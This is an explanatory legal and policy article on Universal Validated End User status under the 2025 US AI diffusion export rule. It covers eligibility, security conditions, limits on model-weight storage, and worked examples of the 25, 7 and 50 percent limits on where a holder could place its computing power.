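# Universal Verified End User status for AI data centers under the 2025 US AI diffusion rule

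## The January 2025 rule and the place of this status in it

Universal Validated End User (UVEU) status was an authorization in US export law for data-center owners headquartered in the United States or one of 18 partner countries. It would have let an approved owner install advanced AI chips in most of the world without a license for each shipment, and the chips would not have counted against the host countries' caps. In return, the owner would have had to meet security conditions and keep fixed shares of its computing power in the United States and the partner countries.

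The status comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule. The Bureau (BIS) is the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, so any claim about the status's effect on the AI industry is hypothetical.

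A company holding Universal Verified End User status could place at most 25 percent of its total AI computing power outside the United States and the 18 partners, and at most 7 percent in any single country outside that group. A holder headquartered in the United States could place at most 50 percent outside the United States. The total included every controlled advanced chip that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned anywhere in the world.

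### Export licenses and the worldwide requirement

An export license is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient abroad. Most goods do not need one. BIS lists the items that may need a license in the Commerce Control List, and its regulations set out which destinations and recipients trigger the requirement. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes the President to regulate exports and directs that the work go mainly through Commerce, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by the audit agency of Congress. Licensing covers exports from the United States, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country.

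US export law also covers many goods that never enter the United States. The diffusion rule would make little sense without this reach, because Nvidia's leading chips are made in Taiwan. BIS can regulate a shipment of those chips from Taiwan to a data center in Malaysia under the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to certain items made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. The diffusion rule widened the version of that rule for advanced chips so that it applied to shipments to any country.

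Before January 2025, BIS aimed its chip controls at particular places. In October 2022 it required licenses for China and for certain blacklisted organizations. In October 2023 it added the other countries on its lists for national-security concerns, missile proliferation and US arms embargoes, and extended the requirement to companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, wherever they operated. BIS imposed these controls because it worried that even a small number of chips could help a hostile military or intelligence service.

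The diffusion rule dealt with large numbers of chips, enough to train the most capable AI models, and with nearly everybody. As the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote it, the rule required a license to send advanced AI chips to any destination in the world, close allies included. It then took much of that requirement back, partly by country and partly by company. (It also put a worldwide license requirement on the weights of the most advanced closed AI models. Weights are the numerical values a model acquires in training, and whoever copies them has the model. UVEU holders would have had to follow rules about where they stored such weights, but the status was mainly about chips.)

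### Three groups of countries

Commentary on the rule generally refers to three tiers. The regulation itself uses lists of countries, but the tier names are convenient.

Tier 1 was the United States and 18 partners. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Italy, Spain, Denmark, Sweden, Norway and Finland. The other six were Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. BIS said it chose these partners because their governments had measures to prevent advanced technology from being diverted, and because local firms were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served American and allied interests. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in Tier 1. The rest, including American allies such as Poland and Portugal, were in the middle group.

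Companies based and located in Tier 1 could generally buy without a license. In its January 2025 fact sheet, the White House said that "no restrictions" applied to chip sales to the 18 partners. This was slightly overstated, because the rule required a one-time certification from each buyer, according to the regulatory text reproduced in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) in AGORA, a public archive of AI laws. The buyer had to promise, among other things, not to pass the chips to companies from outside Tier 1 or rent them to such companies for training the most advanced models. For very large buyers, those receiving the equivalent of about 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the seller also had to file the certification with BIS.

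Tier 3 covered Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. BIS kept its existing strict controls on these destinations. It would have continued to review applications under a presumption of denial, refusing them unless there was a strong reason not to.

All remaining countries were in Tier 2, including India, Israel, Singapore, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and well over a hundred others. BIS would have applied a presumption of approval to license applications for a Tier 2 country until that country reached its allocation, a cap on the licensed chips it could receive from 2025 through 2027. Past the cap, BIS would have denied applications. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm's overview, sums up the treatment of Tier 2 as a presumption of approval, which is accurate only up to the cap.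 Small orders and shipments to data-center owners whom BIS had approved in advance were exempt from the license requirement.

The rule's restrictions depended on both where the chips were going and where the company, or its ultimate parent, had its headquarters. The German subsidiary of a Chinese company would have counted as Chinese. An Indian company building in France could not have used the Tier 1 exemption. UVEU was made for trusted companies building in Tier 2 countries, such as an American cloud company building in Malaysia. Without some advance approval, that company would have needed licenses for any large shipment, and its chips would have counted against Malaysia's cap.

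### How the rule measured computing power

BIS measured caps and percentages in total processing performance, or TPP. Counting chips would not have worked, because a data center may hold several generations of them and a new chip can do the work of many old ones. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. The figure for a company or a country is the sum of the TPP of all its chips.

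Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for AI work when officials were drafting the rule, makes a convenient example. OpenZeka's *NVIDIA H100 Tensor Core GPU*, a vendor's specification page, lists 1,979 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers for the main data-center version. That is a best case. It assumes a shortcut called sparsity, in which the chip skips over zeros in the data and so doubles its apparent speed. TPP leaves the shortcut out, so the figure to use is half as large:

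$$\text{TPP of one H100} \approx \frac{1{,}979}{2} \times 16 \approx 15{,}800$$

The result is the same for 8-bit numbers, which are half as long as 16-bit numbers and which the H100 processes twice as fast. Multiplying by bit length is meant to largely prevent a manufacturer from making a chip look stronger or weaker by quoting its speed at a different precision.

The government's round numbers also imply about 15,800 TPP per advanced chip. The rule's small-order exemption covered up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) matches that threshold to the White House's estimate of roughly 1,700 advanced chips. The country allocation of 790 million TPP, which the White House equated with 50,000 advanced chips, gives about the same ratio. An "H100-equivalent" is thus 15,800 TPP,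 not a physical chip. For hardware newer than the H100, the number of physical chips would usually be lower than the number of H100-equivalents, since newer chips tend to have a higher TPP.

Not every processor entered the sum. What counted were chips in export category 3A090.a, which covers two kinds:

- chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more
- chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a "performance density" of at least 5.92, where performance density is roughly TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters

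The H100's performance is more than three times the 4,800 threshold. The density test covers smaller chips with high performance for their area, which a buyer could otherwise acquire in bulk. Somewhat weaker chips fall under a neighboring category, 3A090.b. BIS kept those under the older, narrower license requirements and did not count them toward a UVEU holder's shares.

### From the older program to UVEU

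BIS already approved some recipients in advance before the January 2025 rule, through its Validated End User program. Under ordinary licensing, an exporter applies for permission to make particular shipments, and BIS reviews the recipient each time. Under the Validated End User program, the government examines the recipient once, at length, and if it approves, exporters may ship the listed items to that recipient without individual licenses. A committee of officials from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy decides which recipients to approve. For years the program served only recipients in China and India. That older branch still exists, and Miller & Chevalier note that BIS removed three Chinese facilities from it at the end of 2025.

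The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opened its Validated End User program to data centers in the autumn of 2024. By then, the chip controls of 2022 and 2023 required licenses for exports to many countries that the United States did not regard as adversaries, and cloud companies wanted to build in some of them. BIS's *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024) presents the change as a bargain in which a data center would meet strict requirements "up front" and American exporters could then ship to it under one general authorization.

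According to the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal, BIS required applicants to describe their physical security, network, supply chain and rules on employee access, and in most cases to list their current and potential customers. The host country's government had to give the US assurances about safe use of the technology. BIS would then set conditions to suit the risks of each case. It also renamed the older China and India branch "General VEU" to distinguish it from "Data Center VEU".

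This version took effect on October 2, 2024, and lasted about three and a half months. The diffusion rule then split it into a universal and a national authorization. National Validated End User status (NVEU) covered one company in one country, with its own ceiling on TPP, and was open to companies from Tier 1 and Tier 2. UVEU was open only to companies headquartered in Tier 1. It replaced site-by-site approval with a single authorization for every country outside Tier 3, and replaced conditions written for each applicant with one published set. It also introduced the geographic shares. Under the 2024 version, BIS had assessed whether a given data center was safe but had not limited how a company distributed its chips around the world.

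The regulation uses "Validated" throughout, in keeping with the older program, but the White House fact sheet uses "Universal Verified End User", and many later accounts copied the fact sheet. Both names refer to the same status and have the same abbreviation.

### The timetable

The diffusion rule was an interim final rule, which an agency can put into force while it is still collecting public comments. It took effect on January 13, 2025, a week before the change of administration, and appeared in the Federal Register on January 15. Companies did not have to comply until May 15, 2025, or until January 15, 2026 for three paragraphs of the security guidelines, including those on baseline protection of chips and data and on cybersecurity measures specific to AI. BIS said the delay gave companies time to study the rule and comment on it. Morrison Foerster pointed out at the time that the delay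 also let the incoming administration keep, change or drop the rule before anyone had to comply.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told companies on its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* page that the new exceptions and authorizations were available on publication, for anyone able to move quickly. Within weeks, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* (2025), a notice to exporters dated January 29, announced the export-filing codes C76, for shipments to UVEU holders, and C77, for NVEU.

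The May 13 announcement did not remove the rule from the regulations. The text was still there, unenforced, when GAO examined the matter a year later. Commerce formally repealed the rule only in late 2026, according to Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026), around the time of the November 19 rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the November rule restored the earlier license requirements and extended them to five more countries.

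## Who could hold the status and what it required

Section 748.15 of BIS's regulations covers who may apply for UVEU status and how, and supplement 10 to part 748 contains 19 numbered conditions for the holder. The example of an American cloud provider that wanted to install a large number of AI chips in Malaysia in early 2025 helps explain these terms.

### Eligibility

An applicant or its ultimate parent had to be headquartered in a Tier 1 country. An American company would have qualified, and so would its Malaysian subsidiary.

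The wording was probably looser than BIS intended. In the text that AGORA reproduces, it is enough for either the firm or its parent to be headquartered in an eligible country, so read literally, a firm based in Dublin with a parent in Mumbai would also have qualified. BIS worded its exemption for ordinary sales within Tier 1 to exclude such firms, and it had no obvious reason to be more lenient with a much broader permission.

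A holder's data centers could be anywhere outside Tier 3. Law firms' summaries of the rule differ on which countries were under arms embargoes. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Designed to Protect American AI* (2025) includes Cyprus, a member of the European Union. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) omits both Cyprus and Burma. Neither lists Malaysia.

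### The application

The owner of the chips had to apply. Most of the application consisted of plans for cybersecurity, logging and monitoring, staff security, handling incidents, and keeping Chinese equipment out of the supply chain. According to the copy of the requirements on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes trade regulations, the company also had to describe how much computing power each type of use would need. It had to disclose any business with governments or militaries in Tier 3.

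BIS no longer asked UVEU applicants for a list of customers, though it still asked NVEU applicants for one. This was a real concession to cloud companies, whose customer lists are long and confidential.

The company then had to certify that it would follow supplement 10. For the three sets of security requirements with the January 2026 deadline, including staff vetting, it only had to promise to comply later. A company could therefore have applied, and in principle received chips, before its sites met those standards.

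The same committee of four departments that ran the older program decided who received the status. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, which sets out procedures dating from 2007, requires a unanimous vote to approve an applicant. A department that disagreed with the outcome could appeal to a more senior interagency committee.

BIS was to decide complete UVEU applications within 30 days of receiving them, "as appropriate". Under the 2007 procedures, the 30 days start only when all the departments have the complete application, and they pause whenever the committee is waiting for more information from the applicant. The speed of the process would have depended largely on how readily officials treated an application as complete.

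BIS also gave up the right to add requirements beyond supplement 10 when first granting the status, but the committee kept considerable discretion over whether to approve an applicant. BIS's *§ 748.15 Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)* (2024) lists factors for the committee to weigh, including the applicant's export-control record, technology plans and relationships with foreign companies. The diffusion rule did not change that paragraph.

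A company that BIS refused would have faced no new license requirement and could still have applied for ordinary licenses. After approving a company, BIS would have added it to a public list in its regulations and given it a letter to show suppliers until the list was updated.

### Leased and partner-run sites

A data center may involve several companies, with one owning the building, another guarding it, another owning the servers and another running them. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged this in its published answers to questions, and had the owner of the chips apply and name the other parties. If a different company operated the chips, it needed its own UVEU status.

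Had the American company built the Malaysian site, bought the chips and run them itself, one authorization would have been enough.

Suppose the company leased a hall from a Malaysian landlord and installed and ran its own servers there, while the landlord supplied the building, power and guards. On a narrower reading of the rule, the landlord would not have needed the status because it would not have operated the chips. The company would still have had to name the landlord in its application and attach the landlord's signed certification for the conditions it controlled, such as guard patrols. Perkins Coie read the rule more strictly, writing that both the owner and the operator of a data center needed authorization, which would have included the landlord. The narrower reading seems better, because outside certifications would have had little purpose if everyone involved had to hold the status.

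Holders could use the chips only at their "own facility". In the older China and India branch of the program, BIS also allowed facilities over which the recipient had effective control, but it did not extend that wording to data centers. Read strictly, "own facility" would have ruled out leased buildings. That is difficult to reconcile with BIS's own answers, in which it assumed that the building may belong to someone else.

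If a Malaysian telecom company had operated the American company's servers, the telecom company would have needed UVEU status, which a Malaysian company could not get without a Tier 1 parent. If a Malaysian investment fund had owned the chips and the American company had run them, the fund would have had to apply, under the same restriction. Both arrangements would have needed another route, such as NVEU status or ordinary licenses.

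SemiAnalysis (2025), a chip-industry newsletter, warned that the rule threatened the business case of many colocation providers (firms that rent out data-center space) with large projects in Tier 2 countries. The operator requirement accounts for only part of that risk. A provider would have been fairly safe if its tenant held UVEU status and ran the servers, but more at risk if it had planned to run the servers itself or rent to firms without the status.

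### Security, ownership and supply chain

The Bureau of Industry and Security believed that chips and models faced some risk of theft or diversion even when a vetted company held them in an allied country. It therefore required the company's data centers to meet security standards consistent with FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the US government's program for approving cloud services, along with several extra controls. An accredited outside assessor had to attest to this every year. Because large American cloud companies already ran some facilities at that level for federal agencies, much of the cost would have come from extending it to ordinary commercial sites abroad. Server areas could not have windows, and each site needed either a round-the-clock roving patrol or an intrusion-detection system with a 15-minute response time. Staff vetting might have been as troublesome as any technical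 requirement. The company had to deny unescorted access to anyone who had worked for a government, military or intelligence service in Tier 3, or for an organization on the Entity List, the US export blacklist. Anyone who had worked for another Chinese company, such as a former engineer in Alibaba's cloud business, needed additional vetting for continuing ties.

The supply-chain conditions covered more than the chips in the Malaysian building. The holder had to show that it had eliminated its dependence on advanced AI chips and advanced networking equipment from companies headquartered in Tier 3, and on any equipment or services that the Federal Communications Commission lists as a security risk. The whole corporate group had to be free of ties, including joint research, to the military and intelligence users that US export rules single out. The group also had to follow US limits on investing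 in certain Chinese technology companies, even if it was not American. A holder listed on a Tier 1 stock exchange had to tell BIS about stakes held by Tier 3 investors unless they were below 1 percent or $1 million, whichever was lower. For a company worth $1 trillion, $1 million is one millionth of the shares, and a widely traded company would have struggled to trace holdings that small.

### Opening sites and moving chips

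Even after approval, the company had to notify BIS of a data center in a new location 180 days before the first shipment there, and give its physical address. The wait would probably have mattered little for a new building, since construction usually takes longer than six months. It would have been more of a nuisance for a leased hall with power already connected, where the company might have paid rent on empty space.

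The company had to give a second notice, of 60 days, when it wanted to move chips between countries under its authorization, or when it planned construction or installation in a country it had not mentioned in an earlier notice. The Malaysian project could have required both notices.

Under the 60-day provision, BIS kept the right to require licenses for the transfers and to impose additional conditions for entering the new country. The notice that announced the new export-filing codes, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*, describes UVEU as "a single authorization" for building data centers around the world, which was true on the day of approval. But a company approved on standard terms could later have faced special terms for a new country, such as Malaysia, that it could not have known when it applied.

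The company could move chips among its own authorized sites, subject to these notices. Selling used chips to another Malaysian firm would have required separate permission.

### What the chips could be used for

BIS's main restriction was on training the most advanced closed models, those whose developers do not publish the weights. The threshold was initially $10^{26}$ computational operations used in training. According to Perkins Coie, this was roughly double the amount used to train the most advanced models of the time, so no existing model was affected. 16,000 H100 chips running at 40 percent of their rated speed on 16-bit numbers would need about six months to perform that many operations.

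The rule did not control closed models trained with less computing power than it would take to match the best openly published model. The computing-power threshold for control would therefore have risen as open models improved.

A UVEU holder needed BIS's permission to train a controlled model, even in part, outside Tier 1. It also needed permission to rent out computing power for such training to a customer headquartered outside Tier 1, wherever the machines were. An American holder would therefore have needed permission to rent computing power in Ohio to an Emirati customer training a controlled model, but not to train smaller, uncontrolled models in Malaysia.

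Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further to adapt it, was allowed within a limit:

$$\text{fine-tuning operations} \leq 0.25 \times \text{operations in the original training}$$

For a model trained with $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations, the company could have used up to $5 \times 10^{25}$ more for fine-tuning in Malaysia. The allowance grew with the original training run, so a model trained with $4 \times 10^{26}$ operations could have been fine-tuned with up to $10^{26}$, the same amount of computing as the threshold for a controlled model. BIS did not explain in this paragraph how to tell fine-tuning from the later stages of ordinary training, which would have mattered to a developer close to the limit.

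The rule allowed inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests, without a separate quantity limit. The company could rent out servers for inference or sell access to a model through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. BIS would have prohibited these services only if it put equivalent restrictions on computing in the United States. A Malaysian data center could thus have served the most advanced models to customers across the region, even though the company would have needed permission to train them there.

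The holder also had to ensure that its chips, including those it rented to customers, did not support Tier 3 militaries, censorship, unlawful surveillance or other human-rights abuses.

### Storing model weights

The company would normally have needed a copy of the model's weights in Malaysia to answer requests there. BIS allowed a holder to store the weights of controlled models in Tier 1. Outside Tiers 1 and 3, a holder could store them only at a facility that had an owner or operator with a Tier 1 headquarters or ultimate parent and that met the three sets of security requirements due in January 2026. The company's own Malaysian site could have qualified.

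Inside the site, the weights had to be on dedicated devices that held no other organization's data. The company also had to cap the rate at which information could leave through any interface connected to the weights, directly or indirectly. If the permitted rate was high enough to extract the whole model within six months, access had to go through a narrow, closely reviewed API. Suppose the weights filled two terabytes:

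$$\frac{2 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bytes}}{1.58 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds}} \approx 127{,}000\ \text{bytes per second}$$

That is far slower than a home internet connection. Nearly any interface serving many customers at once would have exceeded that speed, so commercial services would normally have used the narrow API.

None of this applied to intentional publication. A developer remained free to release its weights to the whole world, China included.

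### Reports, audits and losing the status

The company would have reported to BIS on two schedules. Section 748.15 required an inventory every January 15 and July 15 of the chips it had received under the authorization, with dates. Supplement 10 required a fuller report every February 1 and August 1, which also covered its parents and subsidiaries. That report had to give the quantities and types of advanced chips by facility, total computing power, and chips lost, broken, moved or resold. BIS needed these group-wide figures to check compliance with the geographic limits.

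One line of the fuller report appears to contain a drafting error. Read literally, it covers chips installed in every country except those in Tier 3 and those outside Tier 1, which leaves only Tier 1, even though the authorization was for installations in Tier 2. In the next line, BIS asked for total computing power across both groups of countries, so it would still have seen the overall figures.

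Between reports, the company had to notify BIS whenever it failed to meet a requirement. It had to keep records for five years and cooperate with audits of its records and facilities.

Losing the status would have been easier than getting it, because removing a holder required only a majority vote, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the committee procedures. BIS could have revoked the status for one country or worldwide, and could also have denied the company export licenses. BIS could also end a holder's ability to operate in a host country if either government withdrew from an agreement between that country and the United States, so the company might have lost its ability to operate in Malaysia through no fault of its own. The revocation provisions do not cover what would have happened to chips already installed and running.

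## How the 25, 7 and 50 percent limits worked

The geographic limits are in paragraph 6 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, which lists 19 conditions for UVEU holders. A holder headquartered in Tier 1 could not "transfer or install more than 25% of its total AI computing power" outside Tier 1, or more than 7 percent in any single country outside Tier 1. Holders headquartered in the United States also could not transfer or install more than 50 percent of the total outside the United States, "as measured on the reporting dates outlined in Section 10".

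All three percentages have the same denominator: the combined TPP of the 3A090.a chips that the company, its subsidiaries and its parents owned worldwide.

### The limits as formulas

Let $T$ be the company's total AI computing power, $U$ the part in the United States, $P$ the part in the 18 partner countries, and $C_i$ the part in Tier 2 country $i$. For a company with no chips in Tier 3:

$$T = U + P + \sum_i C_i$$

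Every holder had to satisfy two conditions:

$$\sum_i C_i \leq 0.25\,T \qquad\text{and}\qquad C_i \leq 0.07\,T \ \text{ for each country } i$$

A US-headquartered holder also had to satisfy a third:

$$P + \sum_i C_i \leq 0.50\,T$$

Every holder had to keep at least three quarters of its computing power in Tier 1, and an American holder had to keep at least half in the United States.

The 25 and 7 percent limits covered everywhere outside Tier 1, in both Tier 2 and Tier 3. A holder could not send chips to Tier 3 under the authorization, but any controlled chips it still owned in China, bought before the October 2022 controls, would have counted toward its 25 percent limit.

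A company from another Tier 1 country did not have to keep a minimum share of its computing power in its home country. A Canadian cloud company could have kept 75 percent of its computing power in Norway and Texas and none in Canada. It also would not have had to keep any in the United States. An American company would have had to keep at least half its computing power in the United States, so BIS was stricter on this point with American companies than with their competitors from partner countries.

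The 50 percent limit covered partner countries and Tier 2 together. An American company that used its full 25 percent in Tier 2 could have placed only another 25 percent in the partner countries. If it already had 40 percent of its computing power in Europe and Japan, it could have placed only 10 percent in Tier 2, so the 25 percent limit would not have constrained it.

Under the 7 percent limit, a company would have needed data centers in at least four Tier 2 countries to use its full 25 percent, because three countries at 7 percent each come to only 21 percent.

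### Growing at the limit

A company already at one of the limits could still have expanded, provided it also expanded somewhere else. If a company has a share $s$ of its computing power in a place and $s$ is the maximum, each new unit there requires the total to grow by $1/s$ units. One of those units is the new one, so the number it must add elsewhere is:

$$\frac{1}{s} - 1$$

| Limit reached | Units to add elsewhere for each new unit | Where those units could go |
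|---|---|---|
| 7 percent in one Tier 2 country | 13.3 | Any other country outside Tier 3, within the other limits |
| 25 percent in all of Tier 2 | 3 | Tier 1 |
| 50 percent outside the United States | 1 | The United States |

An American company subject to all three limits would have had much less choice about where to put the 13.3 units. It would have had to keep at least 7.1 in the United States and could have put no more than 2.6 in other Tier 2 countries. If it placed as much abroad as the limits allowed, the remaining 3.6 would have gone to the partner countries.

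The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the trade group for American chipmakers, objected in its public comment that for US holders the rule "locks in place the amount of processing performance that can be added" abroad. This is slightly inaccurate, because BIS fixed the shares, and the permitted amounts would have risen with the company's total. The group also objected that the rule did nothing to support installing more computing capacity in the United States. This objection is stronger, since a company could have met the ratio in paragraph 6 either by building more at home or by building less abroad.

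### A worked example

Suppose an American holder owned 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, or about 15.8 billion TPP, with 700,000 in the United States, 200,000 in other Tier 1 countries, 60,000 in Malaysia and 40,000 in India. It wanted to add 130,000 in Malaysia, which would bring the total there to 190,000.

| Limit | Share before | Share after adding 130,000 in Malaysia and nothing elsewhere | Smallest total that would comply |
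|---|---|---|---|
| 7 percent, Malaysia | 6.0% | 16.8% | 2,714,286 |
| 25 percent, all of Tier 2 | 10.0% | 20.4% | 920,000 |
| 50 percent, outside the United States | 30.0% | 38.1% | 860,000 |

The company would have stayed well within the 25 and 50 percent limits. The 7 percent limit binds first, and in this case it is the only one that binds:

$$T \geq \frac{190{,}000}{0.07} \approx 2{,}714{,}000$$

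With the Malaysian chips, the company would have had 1,130,000 H100-equivalents. It would have needed about 1,584,000 more in other countries, roughly 12 times the size of the Malaysian project. The ratio is a little below 13.3 because the company started with some room. It could have added a small number of chips in Malaysia, $x$, without expanding anywhere else:

$$60{,}000 + x \leq 0.07\,(1{,}000{,}000 + x) \quad\Rightarrow\quad x \leq 10{,}752$$

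Every H100-equivalent after that would have required 13.3 elsewhere.

The other two limits would have restricted where the company put the 1,584,000. At a total of 2,714,000, it would have needed to add at least 657,000 in the United States and at least 1,136,000 in Tier 1 as a whole. It could have put up to 449,000 in Tier 2 countries other than Malaysia, with no more than 190,000 in any one of them. A Canadian company with the same distribution of chips would have needed the same total and the same growth in Tier 1, but it would not have had to add any in the United States.

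The company could have avoided adding chips in the United States by spreading the new ones across several Tier 2 countries. Adding 130,000 H100-equivalents in Tier 2 and none at home would have brought its total to 1,130,000, and 7 percent of that is 79,100. It could have met all three limits by adding 19,100 in Malaysia, 39,100 in India and the remaining 71,800 in a third country such as Brazil. For a company with most of its computing power at home, the 7 percent limit would therefore mainly have restricted how much foreign capacity it could put in one country. Customers who needed their data or servers in Malaysia might not have accepted Brazil as a substitute.

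The company could also have waited. If its total doubled every year, it would have reached 2,714,000 after about 17 months, and the Malaysian project would then have fit.

The ceilings could also fall. If the company had retired 150,000 H100-equivalents in the United States without replacing them, its total would have dropped to 850,000 and its ceiling in Malaysia to 59,500. The company would then have been 500 over the limit there, even though it had shipped nothing.

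### Owned and leased chips

A company's total AI computing power was based on the chips it owned, and BIS used the same test in the rule's preamble. Chips it rented would not have counted toward its total or its shares abroad.

This would have given the company in the example another option in Malaysia. It could have owned about 10,750 of the additional H100-equivalents and rented the other 119,250 from a different owner. That owner would have needed its own authorization or licenses, and if it held UVEU status, the chips would have counted toward its own 7 percent limit. A UVEU holder with no other chips in Malaysia would have needed a total of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents to supply that many.

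The limits gave a holder reason to own its chips in the United States and rent them in Tier 2. Suppose the company sold 200,000 of its American H100-equivalents to an outside finance company and leased them back. The chips would have stayed in place and done the same work, but the company's total would have fallen to 800,000 and its 7 percent ceiling in Malaysia to 56,000, below the 60,000 it already had there. BIS did not discuss such arrangements in the preamble. The Semiconductor Industry Association remarked, about AI export controls in general, that organizations can use computing power without physical access to the chips.

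Paragraph 6 did not require the chips to be running, so old but working chips in an American warehouse would apparently have stayed in the total. Keeping 100,000 H100-equivalents in storage would have preserved room for 7,000 in each Tier 2 country. Holders had to report chips that were lost, damaged, resold or no longer working, so BIS would have known when those chips left the total, but it did not mention idle chips.

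### The company's own designs and unfinished chips

Paragraph 6 makes no exception for AI chips that cloud companies design themselves, such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's preamble, category 3A090.a depends only on TPP and performance density, so a company's own chip counted the same way as one from Nvidia. A large stock of in-house chips in the United States would have allowed a company to install more Nvidia chips in Malaysia, while in-house chips in Malaysia would have counted against its limit there.

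Chips below the thresholds did not count toward a company's total computing power or toward the amount it held in any country. A chip with a TPP of 3,000 and an area of 600 square millimeters has a performance density of 5.0, which is below the 5.92 needed for a chip of that power to count. If 300,000 of the example company's American H100-equivalents had been such chips, its total would have been 700,000 and its ceiling in Malaysia 49,000. A company with many chips below the thresholds at home would therefore have had a lower ceiling abroad than one with the same computing power in chips that counted.

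Unfinished chips are harder to classify. In a separate January 2025 rule on chip factories, BIS presumed that wafers and dies (the uncut and cut silicon from which chips are made) for advanced logic chips met the 3A090.a thresholds. The Semiconductor Industry Association warned that BIS would count the same silicon several times as it moved between countries for manufacturing, testing and packaging. In the group's hypothetical example, chips with 0.9 million TPP of actual computing power count as 2.7 million TPP across the countries' allocations.

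That complaint was about the country allocations, and BIS had partly answered it. According to the preamble, shipments under a new license exception for chip manufacturing did not count toward the country caps. But BIS did not say the same about a UVEU holder's shares. It was therefore unclear whether dies that a cloud company owned at a packaging plant in Malaysia counted toward its 7 percent limit there. The phrase "AI computing power" suggests that they did not, since a bare die cannot run a model, but the holder's reports had to include chips that it had transferred and not yet installed. BIS would probably have had to settle this through guidance.

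Replacing old chips with new ones could also have pushed a holder over a limit. Some members of the Semiconductor Industry Association reported that the TPP of their products had risen nearly fourfold in two years. If the example company had replaced its Malaysian chips one for one with chips four times as powerful, its 60,000 H100-equivalents there would have become 240,000, and it would have needed a total of about 3.4 million to stay within the 7 percent limit. If it had upgraded everywhere at the same pace, its shares would not have changed.

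### Stock or flow

The limits can be read in two ways, because "transfer" and "install" are actions, while a share of a company's total describes where its chips are. The limits may have covered all the chips a holder had in a place, however and whenever they got there, or only the chips the holder sent there after it received the status.

The difference would have been large for the example company. If its existing 60,000 H100-equivalents in Malaysia did not count, it would have needed a total of only

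$$\frac{130{,}000}{0.07} \approx 1{,}857{,}000$$

instead of 2,714,000.

Some evidence supports the flow reading. In the preamble, BIS called the country allocations and the NVEU ceilings limits on "installed base", which plainly means a stock, but it did not use that term for UVEU. The Semiconductor Industry Association also wrote about how much computing power a holder could add, though it was making a different point and may not have chosen the word carefully.

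The case for the stock reading is stronger. A limit on flow needs a period, such as a year, and paragraph 6 gives none. Without one, the limit would either apply to everything the holder had ever sent, which is close to a stock, or start again at some unstated date. In the regulatory text that AGORA reproduces, BIS excluded chips exported before 2025 from the country allocations, but paragraph 6 has no similar exclusion, which suggests that older chips count toward its limits. The preamble also introduces the limits as restrictions on where holders could "geographically allocate their AI computing power", which describes a distribution of chips rather than a series of shipments.

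If the 7 percent limit applied to all the chips a company held, a company that already had 10 percent of its chips in one Tier 2 country when it applied would have been over the limit from the first day. BIS did not provide a transition period for such a company.

The verbs may still have mattered if a company exceeded its Malaysian ceiling only because it had retired chips in Ohio. Since it had not transferred or installed anything in Malaysia, it could have argued that it was not in violation and only had to stop adding chips there until its share fell. This seems a fair reading of the 25 and 7 percent limits, but it is less convincing for the 50 percent limit, which BIS tied to measurement on particular dates. A cautious company would have left some margin on all three limits.

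### When BIS would have measured the shares

The reference to reporting dates comes at the end of the second sentence of paragraph 6, after the 50 percent limit. Lawyers usually take a qualifying phrase to apply to the words closest to it, and the 25 and 7 percent limits are in a different sentence. On that reading, an American holder had to be under the 25 and 7 percent limits every day, but under the 50 percent limit only on the reporting dates.

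If the example company had installed 40,000 H100-equivalents in Malaysia in March and 390,000 in the United States in July, its Malaysian share would have risen to 9.6 percent in March and fallen back to just under 7 percent by August 1. The company would have violated the 7 percent limit for about four months if the limit applied continuously, but not at all if BIS measured it only on reporting dates. Under a continuous limit, it would also have had to notify BIS of the violation, since holders had to report any failure to meet a requirement. Such a limit would in effect have forced companies to build in the United States before building abroad.

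The preamble does not help much, because it restates all three limits without mentioning reporting dates, even for the 50 percent limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security may have seen the dates as a minor administrative detail that applied to all three, or it may have left them out of a summary. Checking all three limits at once would have been practical, because the same reports covered the holder's computing power in Tier 1 and Tier 2. Still, the narrower reading follows the text more closely, and a company that relied on the looser one would have been taking a risk.

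The dates were also not entirely clear. "Section 10" is presumably paragraph 10 of the same supplement, which required the February 1 and August 1 reports. The January and July reports under section 748.15 each covered the half-year just ended, but they included only chips the holder had received under data-center authorizations, so BIS could not have calculated a company's total from them.

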